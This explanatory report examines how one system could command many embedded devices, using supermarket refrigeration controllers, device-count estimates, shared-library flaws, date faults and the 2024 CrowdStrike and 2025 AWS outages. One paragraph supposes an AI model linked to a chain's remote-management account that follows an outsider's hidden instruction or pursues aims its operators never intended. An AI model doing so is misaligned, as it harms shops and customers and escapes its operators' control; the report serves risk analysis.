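# Embedded computers in everyday devices and the risk that one system gains control of many of them

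## What is an embedded computer, and how can one system command many of them?

An embedded computer is a computer built into a device to run it. Freezers, cars, lifts, boilers, electricity meters and factory machines contain them, usually with no keyboard or other outward sign of a running program. Many of these computers now exchange data with other machines so that owners and manufacturers can monitor equipment, adjust it and replace its software remotely. The same links can let one faulty update, one intruder or one artificial intelligence (AI) system affect a very large number of devices at once. How likely that is and how much harm it would do depend a good deal on how a particular device receives its commands.

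Danfoss' manual *Controller for temperature control EKC 202A, B, C* (2018) describes a 200-gram controller for cold rooms and refrigerated cabinets, such as supermarket freezers. A sensor measures the air temperature next to the evaporator, the coil that cools the cabinet. The controller compares the reading with a target temperature (the set point) and switches the compressor on or off through a relay, an electrically operated switch. With the factory settings, the compressor starts when the air is more than 2 degrees above a set point of 2 °C and stops when the air has cooled back to the set point. Frozen food needs a much lower set point, and the controller accepts anything from −50 to +50 °C. Ice builds up on the evaporator, so every eight hours the controller uses another relay to run a defrost cycle, which melts the ice with an electric heater or hot gas. Cooling resumes after 45 minutes,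 or earlier if the installer has set a sensor to end the defrost.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this arrangement a control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller computes a response, and an actuator (a motor, valve or switch) carries it out. Firmware is the software stored inside the device that makes the hardware work. Settings, such as the set point and the defrost interval, are numbers that the firmware reads and that anyone with access can change, while the rule for starting the compressor is part of the firmware itself. A command can only change a setting or trigger an action that the firmware provides for. An update replaces the firmware, and so can replace the whole list of commands that the device accepts.

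An industrial controller, or programmable logic controller (PLC), reads sensors and drives motors, valves or switches in a plant. The freezer controller leaves the factory with its program already written, but a plant's engineers write the program for a PLC, so the same model may run a bottling line in one place and a pumping station in another. Operational technology (OT) is the wider term for all the computers and software that monitor or control physical processes. NIST counts building automation, transport systems and door access systems as OT along with factory controls. A supermarket's refrigeration controls are also OT.

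On its own, the freezer controller responds only to the buttons on its front and the switches wired to it. When an installer plugs in a communication module and gives the controller an address, it becomes a connected device, which is one whose embedded computer exchanges data with other machines over a network. Connected devices together make up the Internet of Things (IoT). A supervising computer in the shop can then read the temperature, start a defrost, switch the cabinet lights or change the set point for the night. Danfoss' *System Manager AK-SM 800A series* (2026) describes one such supervisor, itself an embedded computer. Its larger versions oversee up to 170 controllers and run common schedules for defrosting, lighting and shutdown. Staff can open the supervisor's screens in an ordinary web browser.

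Shops have reasons to want their refrigeration connected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, European rules require timestamped temperature records and an alarm when a cabinet warms up, and the connection also allows remote maintenance. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the security firm Synacktiv, said in The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026) that users usually open a web page, enter a password and choose a temperature. He said such systems are normally on a closed network, but a number of them end up exposed to the internet. Danfoss tells customers not to connect its supervisor to a public network.

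### Control points

A control point is any server, account, key or management program from which many devices accept commands or updates. The supervisor in the shop is a small one. Larger control points are above it, and they differ in what they allow an operator to do.

Many manufacturers run a cloud server, a computer in a data centre that receives reports from their devices and lets customers operate them by phone or browser. Typically the device opens the connection and keeps it open, so the customer's firewall doesn't have to admit connections from outside. This also gives whoever controls the server a connection to every device linked to it. What they can do with that connection depends on the service. Some services only collect readings, while others relay every command a user could give at the front panel.

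The update service distributes new software. To stop devices from installing unauthorized software, the maker attaches a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute and that the device can check with a matching public key. Danfoss signs the packages for its supervisor this way, and a user has to start the installation, whereas many consumer products install updates automatically. A valid signature shows where a package came from and that nobody has altered it since, but an update with a bug still passes the check, as does a malicious one if a thief or an employee has misused the key. Fu, Drobnis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety and Security for Intelligent Infrastructure*, warned that attackers can use updates to corrupt a device, though they also thought that equipment used for decades needs updates.

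Chains, utilities and maintenance contractors use remote-management programs to run equipment at many sites from one screen. Here the control point is an account, which may well belong to a contractor who serves several chains. One account can control equipment from different makers. Even Danfoss's shop-level supervisory controller works with some refrigeration devices made by other companies.

A password or flaw shared by many devices is an unintended control point. In 2025 the security firm Armis found ten flaws in refrigeration controllers from Copeland, a large American maker. In *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*, Jacobs describes one flaw in which the controllers generated a new administrator password every day from the date, so anyone who knew the pattern could work it out. Copeland's vice president of software said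 that customers had asked for repeatable passwords; the company has since removed them. Unlike a cloud server, a shared flaw doesn't give an intruder a central place from which to address every device. The intruder has to find and contact each one, though a script can do this quickly if the devices can be reached from the open internet.

An AI assistant becomes a control point when someone gives it permission to issue commands. Suppose a supermarket chain connects a language model to its remote-management program so that a manager can type a request to adjust the dairy cabinets for the night. The assistant can then do anything that its account on the program allows, without exploiting a security flaw or stealing a password. It might misread the manager's request, follow an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a message, or pursue an aim that its operators never intended, and the cabinets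 would receive the same valid command in each case.

### How many devices fail together

Analysts call failures correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each were independent. Several mechanisms cause this, and three invented examples show how they differ.

Suppose a maker ships firmware that mishandles the 29th of February, and at midnight 50,000 freezer controllers in a dozen countries stop regulating temperature. This is a common-cause failure, because the controllers fail from a fault they share and not because one affected another. A monoculture, meaning a population of systems that run the same software or hardware, is especially prone to such failures. Fu and colleagues noted that operators often deploy hundreds of thousands of devices with similar or identical hardware and software, and that an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise the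 rest.

A cascading failure spreads because one system depends on another that has failed. Suppose the controller of a cooling-water pump breaks down at a cold store. The compressors overheat and shut down to protect themselves, the store stops dispatching, and by the next evening the shops it supplies have empty cabinets, even though their own freezers still work. NIST gives a larger hypothetical case, in which a power company loses the microwave link it uses to monitor and control its grid. A large generator goes offline because it is unsupervised, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that stops refineries and water treatment. The machines in such a chain need not share any software. Limiting dependence between systems helps, and Fu and colleagues compare this remedy to the watertight compartments of a ship.

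A wrong command can also cause harm when every device is working properly. For example, a technician might mean to shut down the freezers in one shop that is about to close, but select all 400 shops in the chain by mistake. Every controller would receive a valid command and carry it out. The same thing would happen if an intruder or an AI system sent that command.

Each mechanism needs its own remedy. A chain that buys devices from several makers has some protection against the leap-year bug, but none against a management program that commands all the makes at once. Real events can also combine the mechanisms. An intruder might use a shared flaw to send wrong commands, and the devices' response might then overload something that other systems depend on.

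### Stopping and obeying

A refrigerator that has stopped working and one that someone else controls may look the same to shop staff, since the food can get warm in either case. NIST lists the two as separate incidents, the first as loss of control and the second as unauthorized changes to commands or alarm thresholds.

Engineers have long planned for devices that stop or lose contact. After several cabinets defrost together, the controller in the Danfoss manual waits for a signal to resume cooling. If none arrives, it resumes by itself, after 20 minutes on the factory setting. If a defrost command doesn't arrive over the network, an internal timer starts the defrost. The food should therefore stay cold even if someone cuts the network cable. An installer can also wire the compressor relay so that cooling continues when the controller loses power, and the alarm relay trips when the controller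 is dead.

None of this helps much against a wrong command that is transmitted correctly. The manual describes upper and lower limits on the set point, meant to keep anyone from entering a damaging value by accident. But the factory limits span the full 100 degrees, and the limits are among the settings listed for operation over the data link. They protect more against mistakes than against an intruder with full access.

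A device under someone else's control can also be harder to notice than one that has stopped. Someone with access can change the threshold for the high-temperature alarm, and a supervisor's display is only as reliable as the software behind it. Researchers at the industrial security firm Claroty found flaws in the AK-SM 800A and in a Copeland supervisor that would have let an attacker manipulate the cooling while the system went on reporting normal temperatures, Food & Drink Business reported. Both makers have issued fixes. NIST recommends that plants be able to fall back from full automation to manual operation. Staff can do so at once when a device has stopped, but if someone else is controlling it, they must first find that out and cut the link.

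A person or program that can command a freezer can usually stop it, but may also be able to stop it, for instance by crashing it, without being able to make it do anything else. An outage across a million devices is therefore weak evidence that anyone could command them.

### Three questions about any scenario

Anyone who claims that one system could take over many devices needs to establish how many devices it can reach, which commands they accept from it, and what physical effect those commands have. The system's power may be large in one of these respects and small in the others, as some invented freezer cases show.

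| Case | Devices reached | Commands accepted | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service collects readings but cannot change settings | 100,000 freezers | None | None |
| A technician stands at one cabinet with full access | One freezer | Every setting | One cabinet of spoiled food |
| A chain's account controls only the cabinet lights | Up to 68,000 freezers in 400 shops | Lights on or off | Dark cabinets, cold food |
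| The same account can also order a shutdown | Up to 68,000 freezers in 400 shops | Cooling on or off | Spoiled food across the chain |
| An intruder can change the set point of a laboratory freezer | One freezer | One setting | Loss of samples that nobody can replace |

A maker's market share sets an upper limit on how many sites one system could reach through flaws in that maker's products. The actual number depends on the devices' models, software versions and passwords, and on whether they face the internet. Jacobs reports that Copeland's software chief said about two-thirds of North American grocery stores use the company's products, but that the flaws did not concern all of them. When attackers warmed supermarket freezers in France in October 2026, they affected 700 of 10,000 sites, according to a minister's count reported in The Indian Express' *How hackers overheated French supermarket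 fridges*.

The range of commands tends to depend on the type of control point. An account on a management program can issue only the commands that its permissions and the firmware allow. A signing key is more dangerous, since new firmware can remove the old firmware's limits. A control point that reaches more devices may also allow fewer commands. For example, the maker's reporting service may receive data from every freezer but be unable to control any of them, while full access may require somebody to stand in front of the machine.

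A command cannot make a device do more than its hardware allows. The thermostat on a freezer can only run the compressor or leave it off. In a later wave of the 2026 attacks, a butcher in Athens found his refrigeration unit set to 150 °C. Through the thermostat, that setting has the same effect as 40 °C. The compressor stays off and the cabinet drifts towards room temperature, apart from any heat that the defrost cycle adds. Food also takes a while to warm, so somebody may have time to intervene. In Athens, the technician needed two hours to regain control, and the meat was unharmed, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

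Many devices acting together can have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. One compressor starting alone does not matter to the electricity supply, but a great many starting in the same second may. According to the Danfoss manual, an installer can guard against this on a small scale by setting each controller to wait up to ten minutes after a power cut, so that the cabinets do not all draw current at once and overload the supply.

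## How many devices contain computers, and what do they share?

The market research firm IoT Analytics estimates that the world had 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025. Of these, 45% were enterprise connections, which serve organisations rather than consumers. Other published totals run from about 4 billion to more than 50 billion, mainly because analysts count different things. The table compares the IoT Analytics figure with those from Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), Saunders's *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Analysys Mason, 2026), TechInsights' *Global Connected and IoT Device Installed Base Forecast 2018–2028* and ABI Research's *Connected Devices Installed Base by Type* (2024).

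| Analyst | Total | Date | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT Analytics | 21.1 billion | End of 2025 | Wireless devices, plus the gateways and controllers that link wired equipment; no computers, phones or tablets |
| Transforma Insights | 21 billion | End of 2025 | IoT devices on every type of network, from Bluetooth to satellite |
| Saunders | More than 4 billion | 2025 | Only connections over mobile phone networks and low-power wide-area networks |
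| TechInsights | 32 billion | End of 2023 | IoT devices together with mobile computing and the connected home |
| ABI Research | 53.6 billion | 2024 | Connected devices of all kinds, including routers, accessories and sensor nodes |

The smallest total comes from a firm that advises mobile operators. A companion forecast, *IoT forecast* (Saunders and Kasujee, 2026), covers the successive generations of mobile phone network and the low-power networks that carry small messages over long distances. It does not list Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so it excludes most household devices. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) gives IoT Analytics' breakdown, in which Wi-Fi has 32% of connections, Bluetooth 24% and mobile networks 22%. The mobile share is about 4.6 billion connections, so the two firms' figures are not far apart for the connections they both count.

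Counts of connected devices depend heavily on whether they include wired equipment. IoT Analytics' *State of IoT 2024* (2024) counts a gateway, which collects data from several devices and passes it on, but not the wired devices behind it. The total therefore excludes a wired security camera behind a gateway but includes a wireless one. Including the 23.4 billion wired devices left out in 2023 would have raised the published total from 16.6 billion to 40 billion. ABI Research's total is even larger for a similar reason, since accessories and sensor nodes made up 77% of its connected devices by 2023.

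The totals from IoT Analytics and Transforma Insights match, but the firms disagree about the parts, which weakens the match as independent confirmation. Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion devices on mobile networks, while IoT Analytics counts 4.7 billion, according to *Broj IoT veza porastao je za 13 % u 2025*, a report in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. Most of the gap seems to lie in China. Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026) cites a third count, by Berg Insight, of 4.2 billion, of which the three large Chinese operators account for 2.95 billion. Transforma Insights' percentages imply only about 1.3 billion for China. Outside China, the Berg Insight and Transforma Insights counts are fairly close, at roughly 1.25 billion and 1.1 billion. Operators report connections while Transforma Insights counts active devices, so SIM cards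 without a working device may explain part of the difference.

### Computers without a connection

Most embedded computers probably have no data link of their own. They are usually microcontrollers, chips that combine a processor, memory and input and output circuits in one package. *Too cheap to matter* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants took apart a digital pregnancy test, a bicycle light, a hand tool charger and some cheap children's toys, and found mainly small microcontrollers with 16 to 20 pins. A disposable vape can contain one too. One vape uses a chip from a range whose cheapest model costs around 10 US cents in bulk, and buying a general-purpose chip like this can be cheaper than designing a specialized one. Someone has reprogrammed a vape to host a web page, but as sold, such products have no data link through which a remote attacker could reach them.

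Shipment figures are less certain than the device totals. Design & Reuse's *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound* (2022) reports IC Insights' estimate that makers shipped 30.9 billion microcontrollers in 2021, at an average price of 64 cents, and its forecast of 35.8 billion for 2026. Prices have since risen much faster than IC Insights expected. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average of $1.01 for 2025, with shipments up 9% from the year before. heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders* reports that Omdia, another research firm, put 2025 revenue at $22.1 billion. Dividing that revenue by TechInsights' price gives about 22 billion chips. The two firms may define the market differently, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the 2026 forecast was too high.

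Transforma Insights puts shipments of connected devices at 5 billion in 2025. One device can contain many microcontrollers, so comparing this figure with the 22 billion microcontrollers does not show how many of the chips end up connected. Spending is a better guide. IoT Analytics estimates that buyers spent $23.2 billion on microcontrollers in 2024, including $5.1 billion (22%) on chips designed for connected devices.

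A chip without its own connection may still be reachable over a network. Cars, which accounted for a little over 40% of microcontroller sales in IC Insights' 2022 figures, are an example. The chip that runs a car's brakes needs no radio, but it exchanges messages with other computers in the car, and one of those may well have a mobile connection. Whether an outsider can get from that computer to the brake chip depends on how the carmaker has separated them. The vape and the brake controller would both count as unconnected chips, but their risks are quite different.

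### Homes, cars, factories, hospitals and power equipment

Consumer devices are the largest group. Transforma Insights puts them at almost 60% of the installed total in 2025, or roughly 12 billion, including televisions, smart speakers and personal electronics that people carry. IoT Analytics' figures imply a consumer share of 55%. Neither figure is strictly a count of devices in homes.

A recent car commonly contains dozens of embedded computers, called control units, that run functions such as the engine, brakes and windows. Some models have more than a hundred. These units usually share one or two links to the outside, so a car appears in the statistics as a single connection. Saunders counts 400 million automotive connections outside China in 2025. She describes embedded SIMs, which provide a mobile connection without a removable card, as near-universal in new vehicles sold in high-income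 regions. The share is lower among all cars on the road because older cars stay in use for many years.

Totals of connected devices understate the machinery in factories because they count gateways and controllers but not the devices wired to them. In 2023 there were 0.7 billion wired gateways, industrial controllers and similar devices worldwide, each connected to an average of 33 wired devices. IoT Analytics finds that the ratio can exceed 100 to one in a factory. Someone who gains control of one such controller may therefore influence a hundred uncounted sensors and actuators.

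These counts leave out much of the networked equipment in hospitals. IoT Analytics names medical equipment as a common example of the wired devices it leaves out of its main total. The Analysys Mason count would miss an infusion pump on a hospital's own Wi-Fi, though it does include patient monitors that send readings from people's homes over a mobile network.

The best figures for power equipment are for meters. Saunders counts 240 million utility connections outside China in 2025, including water meters and fault sensors as well as electricity meters. Canada, China, Saudi Arabia and France have reached full coverage with smart electricity meters, according to IoT Analytics, and India aims to install 250 million by 2027. Utility connections usually carry small periodic messages such as readings or fault alerts. Some electricity meters also contain a switch that lets the utility cut off a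 customer's supply, and this switch matters far more for safety than the readings.

### Shared chips, suppliers and servers

Products from unrelated brands often contain the same parts. *SoK* (2026), a study of methods for testing firmware, reports that processors based on Arm designs power over 60% of connected devices with limited computing resources. A few companies also supply most of the microcontroller market. Omdia estimates that Infineon, NXP, Renesas, STMicroelectronics and Microchip hold about 80% of it, with Infineon alone at 23.2%. Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) lists about sixty suppliers and gives the top six over 80% of the market.

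These shares overstate how alike the devices are. Arm's customers combine its processor designs with different input and output circuits, and each large chipmaker sells many variants. A program written for one chip often will not run unchanged on another, even if both have the same Arm processor. An intruder who wanted to put malicious firmware on every device with an Arm processor would have to adapt it many times. A flaw in the processor design itself would apply more widely, but the intruder would still need a way to reach it in each product.

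Several of the chipmakers also use outside manufacturers, such as TSMC, GlobalFoundries and UMC, to make some of their microcontrollers. If one of these manufacturers stopped production, new chips would become scarce in many industries at once, but devices already in use would keep working. Finished products can have more in common. A contract manufacturer may build a product that several brands sell under their own names, so two cameras with different labels can have the same circuit board, firmware and factory password.

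Mobile connections depend on an even smaller group of suppliers. Device makers generally add one by buying a module, a small circuit board with its own processor and firmware that handles the radio link. Quectel took 34% of module revenue in 2025 and Fibocom 14%, according to Bug's report of IoT Analytics' figures, and Qualcomm took 73% of revenue from the chips inside. Shares of devices may differ, because faster, more expensive technologies bring in much of the revenue, while NB-IoT, a slow, cheap standard suited to meters, accounts for a third of shipments.

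Five operators managed 83% of the world's mobile IoT connections in 2024, and China Mobile alone had 44%. An operator can disconnect a device, which could be serious for equipment that needs the connection. Running the network does not by itself let an operator start a motor or open a valve, because a well-designed device accepts such commands only from the maker's server and checks who sent them. China Mobile also offers chips, operating systems, modules and platforms for IoT devices, and a customer who buys all of these from one company gives it more ways to access the devices than one who buys only the connection.

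The servers behind the devices are often rented as well. An IoT platform is a set of cloud services that a maker can use to register its products, collect their data and send them updates. In 2019 IoT Analytics found 620 such platforms. Many have since closed or changed business, and SAP, Google Cloud and IBM have left the market. Amazon's and Microsoft's services had by then become the leading cloud-based platforms. An outage at one provider may therefore stop devices from rival brands at the same time. Control of the devices is more divided, because each maker has its own accounts and keys on the platform, so a thief who steals one maker's password does not obtain the others'. That separation might not stop an intruder who controls the platform itself.

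### Ripple20 and URGENT/11

Shared software is harder to trace than shared chips. *SoK* describes microcontroller firmware as typically a single program that combines the maker's own code, hardware drivers, libraries and sometimes a small operating system. A library is ready-made code that programmers include instead of writing their own. The owner of a device cannot easily see which libraries it contains. The library's author normally cannot repair it on devices already in use, because the product's maker has to build new firmware and get it onto them.

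In June 2020 the Israeli security firm JSOF announced 19 flaws, which it called Ripple20, in a library from Treck, a small software company in Ohio. The library handled TCP/IP, the rules machines use to exchange data over the internet and most local networks. Manufacturers had been building it into products for about two decades, either directly or inside components they bought from other companies. JSOF estimated that the library was in hundreds of millions of devices. Affected companies included HP, Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation, Caterpillar and Baxter, whose products range from printers to infusion pumps. The worst flaws could let an attacker run a program on a device just by sending it data over a network.

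A device maker could have the flaws in its products even if its purchasing records never mentioned Treck. In the 1990s, Treck had worked with a Japanese company that went on to sell a related version of the library in Asia under the name Kasago.

Armis, the firm that later examined Copeland's refrigeration controllers, had found a similar case a year earlier. In July 2019 it announced URGENT/11, 11 flaws in IPnet, the network software of the VxWorks operating system. Wind River sells VxWorks for equipment that must respond within a fixed time, such as industrial controllers and patient monitors. Six of the flaws could let an attacker run code remotely, and Armis estimated that URGENT/11 affected 200 million devices. Then a hospital infusion pump turned out to have the same flaws, although it did not run VxWorks.

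Companies other than Wind River's customers also had IPnet in their products, because Interpeak, the Swedish firm that wrote it, had licensed it to several makers of operating systems before Wind River bought the firm in 2006. Armis identified six other operating systems that had included IPnet at some time, and in October 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned hospitals and manufacturers that medical devices might be affected. Some makers had been using the code for years after Interpeak ceased to exist as a separate company.

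Both cases show that many makers can unknowingly sell products with the same flaw, and that buying from several makers protects less than it seems to if they all use the same library. But the totals from JSOF and Armis, like a maker's market share, are only upper limits on how many devices one attacker could have taken over. Makers had switched on different features of the libraries, so not every product had every flaw, and code that takes over a printer would probably just crash a pump.

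### What a device count cannot show

Company fleets give a better idea of how many devices a single organisation might reach. General Motors had more than 16 million connected vehicles in 2021 and aimed for 30 million by 2030. Toyota had passed 10 million. Caterpillar had 1.5 million connected machines in 2024, and the Indian operator Airtel has been connecting 20 million electricity meters under one project that began that year. One control point may reach fewer devices than the whole fleet, because a carmaker can use separate servers and signing keys for different regions or model years. It can also reach more, as when a contractor's account works on devices from several makers.

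The number of devices a program controls is also a poor guide to how much authority it has over them. IoT Analytics describes AI agents at Hitachi that monitor and maintain only 30,000 industrial assets, but with a good deal of autonomy. Fewer than 1% of the 21.1 billion devices had a dedicated AI chip in December 2025, so an AI system that controlled many of them would almost always run elsewhere and depend on the network to reach them.

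The totals also do not separate devices that can do physical harm from those that cannot. Tracking devices made up more than a tenth of IoT connections outside China in 2025, according to Saunders, and an intruder who controls one can falsify the position of a parcel or container but cannot move it. Transforma Insights expects electronic shelf labels to be among the most numerous connected devices by 2035. Altering a million of these labels would be a nuisance for a supermarket chain, while altering a much smaller number of boiler controls could injure people. The distinction is not always clear, because other machines act on sensor readings. If a controller relies on a temperature sensor in a cold store, a false low reading can keep the compressor off as effectively as a stop command.

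## What stops working when the computer, the network or the maker's server fails?

Whether a connected device still works after its own computer, its network or the maker's server fails depends on how many other ways there are to operate it. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) lists four common ways to control a household device: over the internet, over the home network, by hand, and through a combination of methods that use its sensors. A product that relies entirely on the internet is useless when the connection goes down, but one with a handle or a switch may keep working even if its computer fails.

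The least dependent devices still work by hand. The motor in August's smart lock turns an ordinary deadbolt, so when the battery is flat the owner can still use a key from outside or the knob from inside. The Danfoss freezer controller has no such manual fallback, because the cabinet needs it to hold its temperature, but it works without a network. Other products lose some functions. In October 2025 Google ended support for the first two generations of its Nest thermostat. Owners can still set the temperature on the device, but no longer from a phone. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, does not work at all without a connection. An Echo speaker sends what it hears to Amazon's servers for recognition, so voice control stops working when either the network or the cloud service fails, according to *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025).

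How much of a product stops working can depend on what fails. A thermostat that keeps working after the maker shuts down its server may still leave a house without heating if its own circuit board burns out.

### Experiments that disconnected devices

In *Closing the Blinds* (2017), Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster disconnected seven products from the internet but left the home network running. Three stopped working entirely. The other four kept limited functions but lost many of the features that set them apart from ordinary appliances. One product, a sleep monitor, had the sensors to keep reporting bedroom conditions offline, so its dependence on a server was partly the maker's choice.

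In *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices*, Yadav, Brown and colleagues (2019) disconnected eight devices for an hour. Only a TP-Link smart plug and a Nest smoke alarm worked as usual. An Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini responded to their wake words but could only tell the user to check the connection. Phone apps showed the other four (a smart-home hub, a security camera hub, an air quality monitor and a motion sensor) as offline, but the devices themselves may still have been sensing or switching. The paper's summary table rates all eight as partly functional, even though the smoke alarm worked as usual and the voice assistants could do almost nothing.

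When the researchers also restarted the router, the devices sent nearly ten times as much data on reconnecting as after the simpler interruption. The increase hardly matters for eight devices, but if a million homes come back online together, the maker's servers may face far more traffic than on a normal day.

In a larger test, *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (Lazzaro, De Angelis and colleagues, 2024) found no way for the phone app to control the device directly over the home network in 21 of 41 popular products. The apps for those 21 need the internet even when the phone and the device are in the same room. The researchers did not test buttons and switches, so some of the 21 may well be usable by hand. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, advises that devices should keep working if the maker's cloud service fails.

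Local control also carries a security risk. Of the 20 products that offered it, 15 were vulnerable to a replay attack, in which someone on the same network records a command and sends it again later. A maker that adds local control to protect customers from an outage may also give an intruder on the home network another way to operate the device.

All three samples are small and consist of consumer products, so they cannot give a failure rate for connected devices in general, let alone for factories or power stations.

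### The year 2000 and 2038 date faults

Many older programs stored the year as two digits to save memory. When 99 turned to 00 on 1 January 2000, a program that read 00 as 1900 could calculate a negative age or treat a new bank card as long expired. Embedded computers caused particular worry because owners of power stations, pipelines, lifts and hospital equipment often didn't know which chips they had, and replacing a program could mean taking the equipment apart. If even one in a thousand of ten billion chips had failed, ten million devices would have broken, many of them at midnight on the same date.

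Inspections before the year 2000 found that most embedded computers did not keep track of the date. A freezer's defrost timer, for example, only counts elapsed time. The North American Electric Reliability Council, which coordinated the preparations of power companies in the United States and Canada, reported in January 1999 that the faults found so far were mostly wrong dates in logs and on displays, and that they did not appear to threaten the electricity supply.

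Some embedded devices did fail. On 28 December 1999, about 10,000 card terminals in British shops began refusing payments because they checked dates four working days ahead. The shops took payments on paper until the terminals recovered on 1 January. When 2000 began in Japan, an alarm sounded at one nuclear plant and radiation monitoring equipment failed at another, but neither fault endangered the public. Perhaps the most serious harm came from an ordinary computer that kept running. A hospital laboratory system in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so understated the risk that their babies had Down's syndrome in about 150 cases. Staff did not discover the error until May 2000.

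The research firm Gartner estimated that preparing for the date cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. People still disagree about whether that money prevented a disaster. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary, since countries and small businesses that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem in the 1990s, says that companies fixed many serious faults, and that the public then mistook the success of the repairs for proof that there had never been any danger.

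Quiggin's comparison is weaker than it looks, because a firm that made no preparations may still have used software that its supplier had repaired. There is better evidence for embedded computers, because engineers tested equipment before 1 January 2000. In the power industry at least, they found few faults that could stop a physical process. Repairs probably explain much of why banks and government offices had so few failures, but the fears about machinery seem to have been largely exaggerated.

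The next large date fault is due in 2038. Many programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a signed 32-bit number whose largest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that value at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it overflows to −2³¹, which the program reads as a date in December 1901. A 64-bit number avoids the problem for billions of years, and current versions of the main operating systems use one. But a device already installed in a wall or a substation needs new firmware, and its maker may no longer exist to supply it.

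The small damage from the date change in 2000 is only limited reassurance, because far more embedded computers now keep the date. Connected devices, for example, use it to check whether a server's security certificate is still valid. A date fault can cause a mass failure, as it did in 2010, when the chips in about 30 million German bank cards mishandled the new year.

Some devices will also encounter the fault before 2038 because their programs calculate future dates. Others may encounter it early because they take the time from a server, as the smart plug tested by Yadav and colleagues did. If the server supplies a date after January 2038, by mistake or because an intruder has altered it, a vulnerable device may fail the day it receives that date.

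### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security firm, sells a program called the Falcon sensor that watches computers for signs of an intrusion. It runs mainly on office computers and servers, but its failure in 2024 shows that one company's update can stop machines in many organisations at once. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

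The rules relied on a template with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. One of the July rules had no wildcard there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in its memory and crashed. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

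Several checks could have caught the mistake. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's test cases also used a wildcard in the last field, and the program that checked new rules assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values. Customers could delay installing a new version of the sensor until others had tried it, but they could not delay new detection rules. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these rules in stages.

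Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later, but it did not fix those that had already crashed. The sensor starts early in the Windows start-up process, so a computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Microsoft (2024) published a tool that let technicians start a machine from a USB stick or over a local network and remove the file. If the disk was encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker, they might also have to enter a recovery key. The outage itself prevented some organisations from getting these keys, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

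By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike normally sees this number vary by about 1% from week to week. The 99% figure includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so it does not mean that technicians had repaired 99% of the affected machines.

An embedded computer could be harder to repair after a similar fault. It may have no screen, keyboard or USB port, and a technician might have to climb a roof or open a machine to reach it.

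### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents servers and software to other companies, including many makers of connected devices. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers of its northern Virginia data centres became unable to make new connections to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses machines use to reach it.

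One AWS program draws up plans for DynamoDB's addresses, and a second program applies them. The second program runs as three copies, which is meant to keep the system working if one fails. That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The faster copy, which was clearing out outdated plans, deleted the old plan and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automatic system could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to intervene.

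They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage had started a cascading failure. The system that manages AWS's physical servers checks each of them every few minutes, and it had lost contact with a large number. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts took so long that they expired and had to start again. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Customers could not start new virtual servers until 10:37 a.m., although those already running stayed up. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., while *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, says it lasted more than 15 hours.

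The failure also affected some companies with servers elsewhere. Customers of AWS's Redshift database in every region temporarily lost one method of logging in, because a defect made that method depend on a service in Virginia.

Amazon acknowledged that the outage affected its subsidiaries, but AWS's account does not name any household devices. Users reported that Alexa did not respond and that Ring doorbells and cameras were offline. Owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers reported that they could not change the temperature. The company later added Bluetooth control for use during outages. Data Center Knowledge reported that an earlier DynamoDB failure, in 2015, also affected the Amazon Echo and Nest.

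### Numbers, repair time and manual operation

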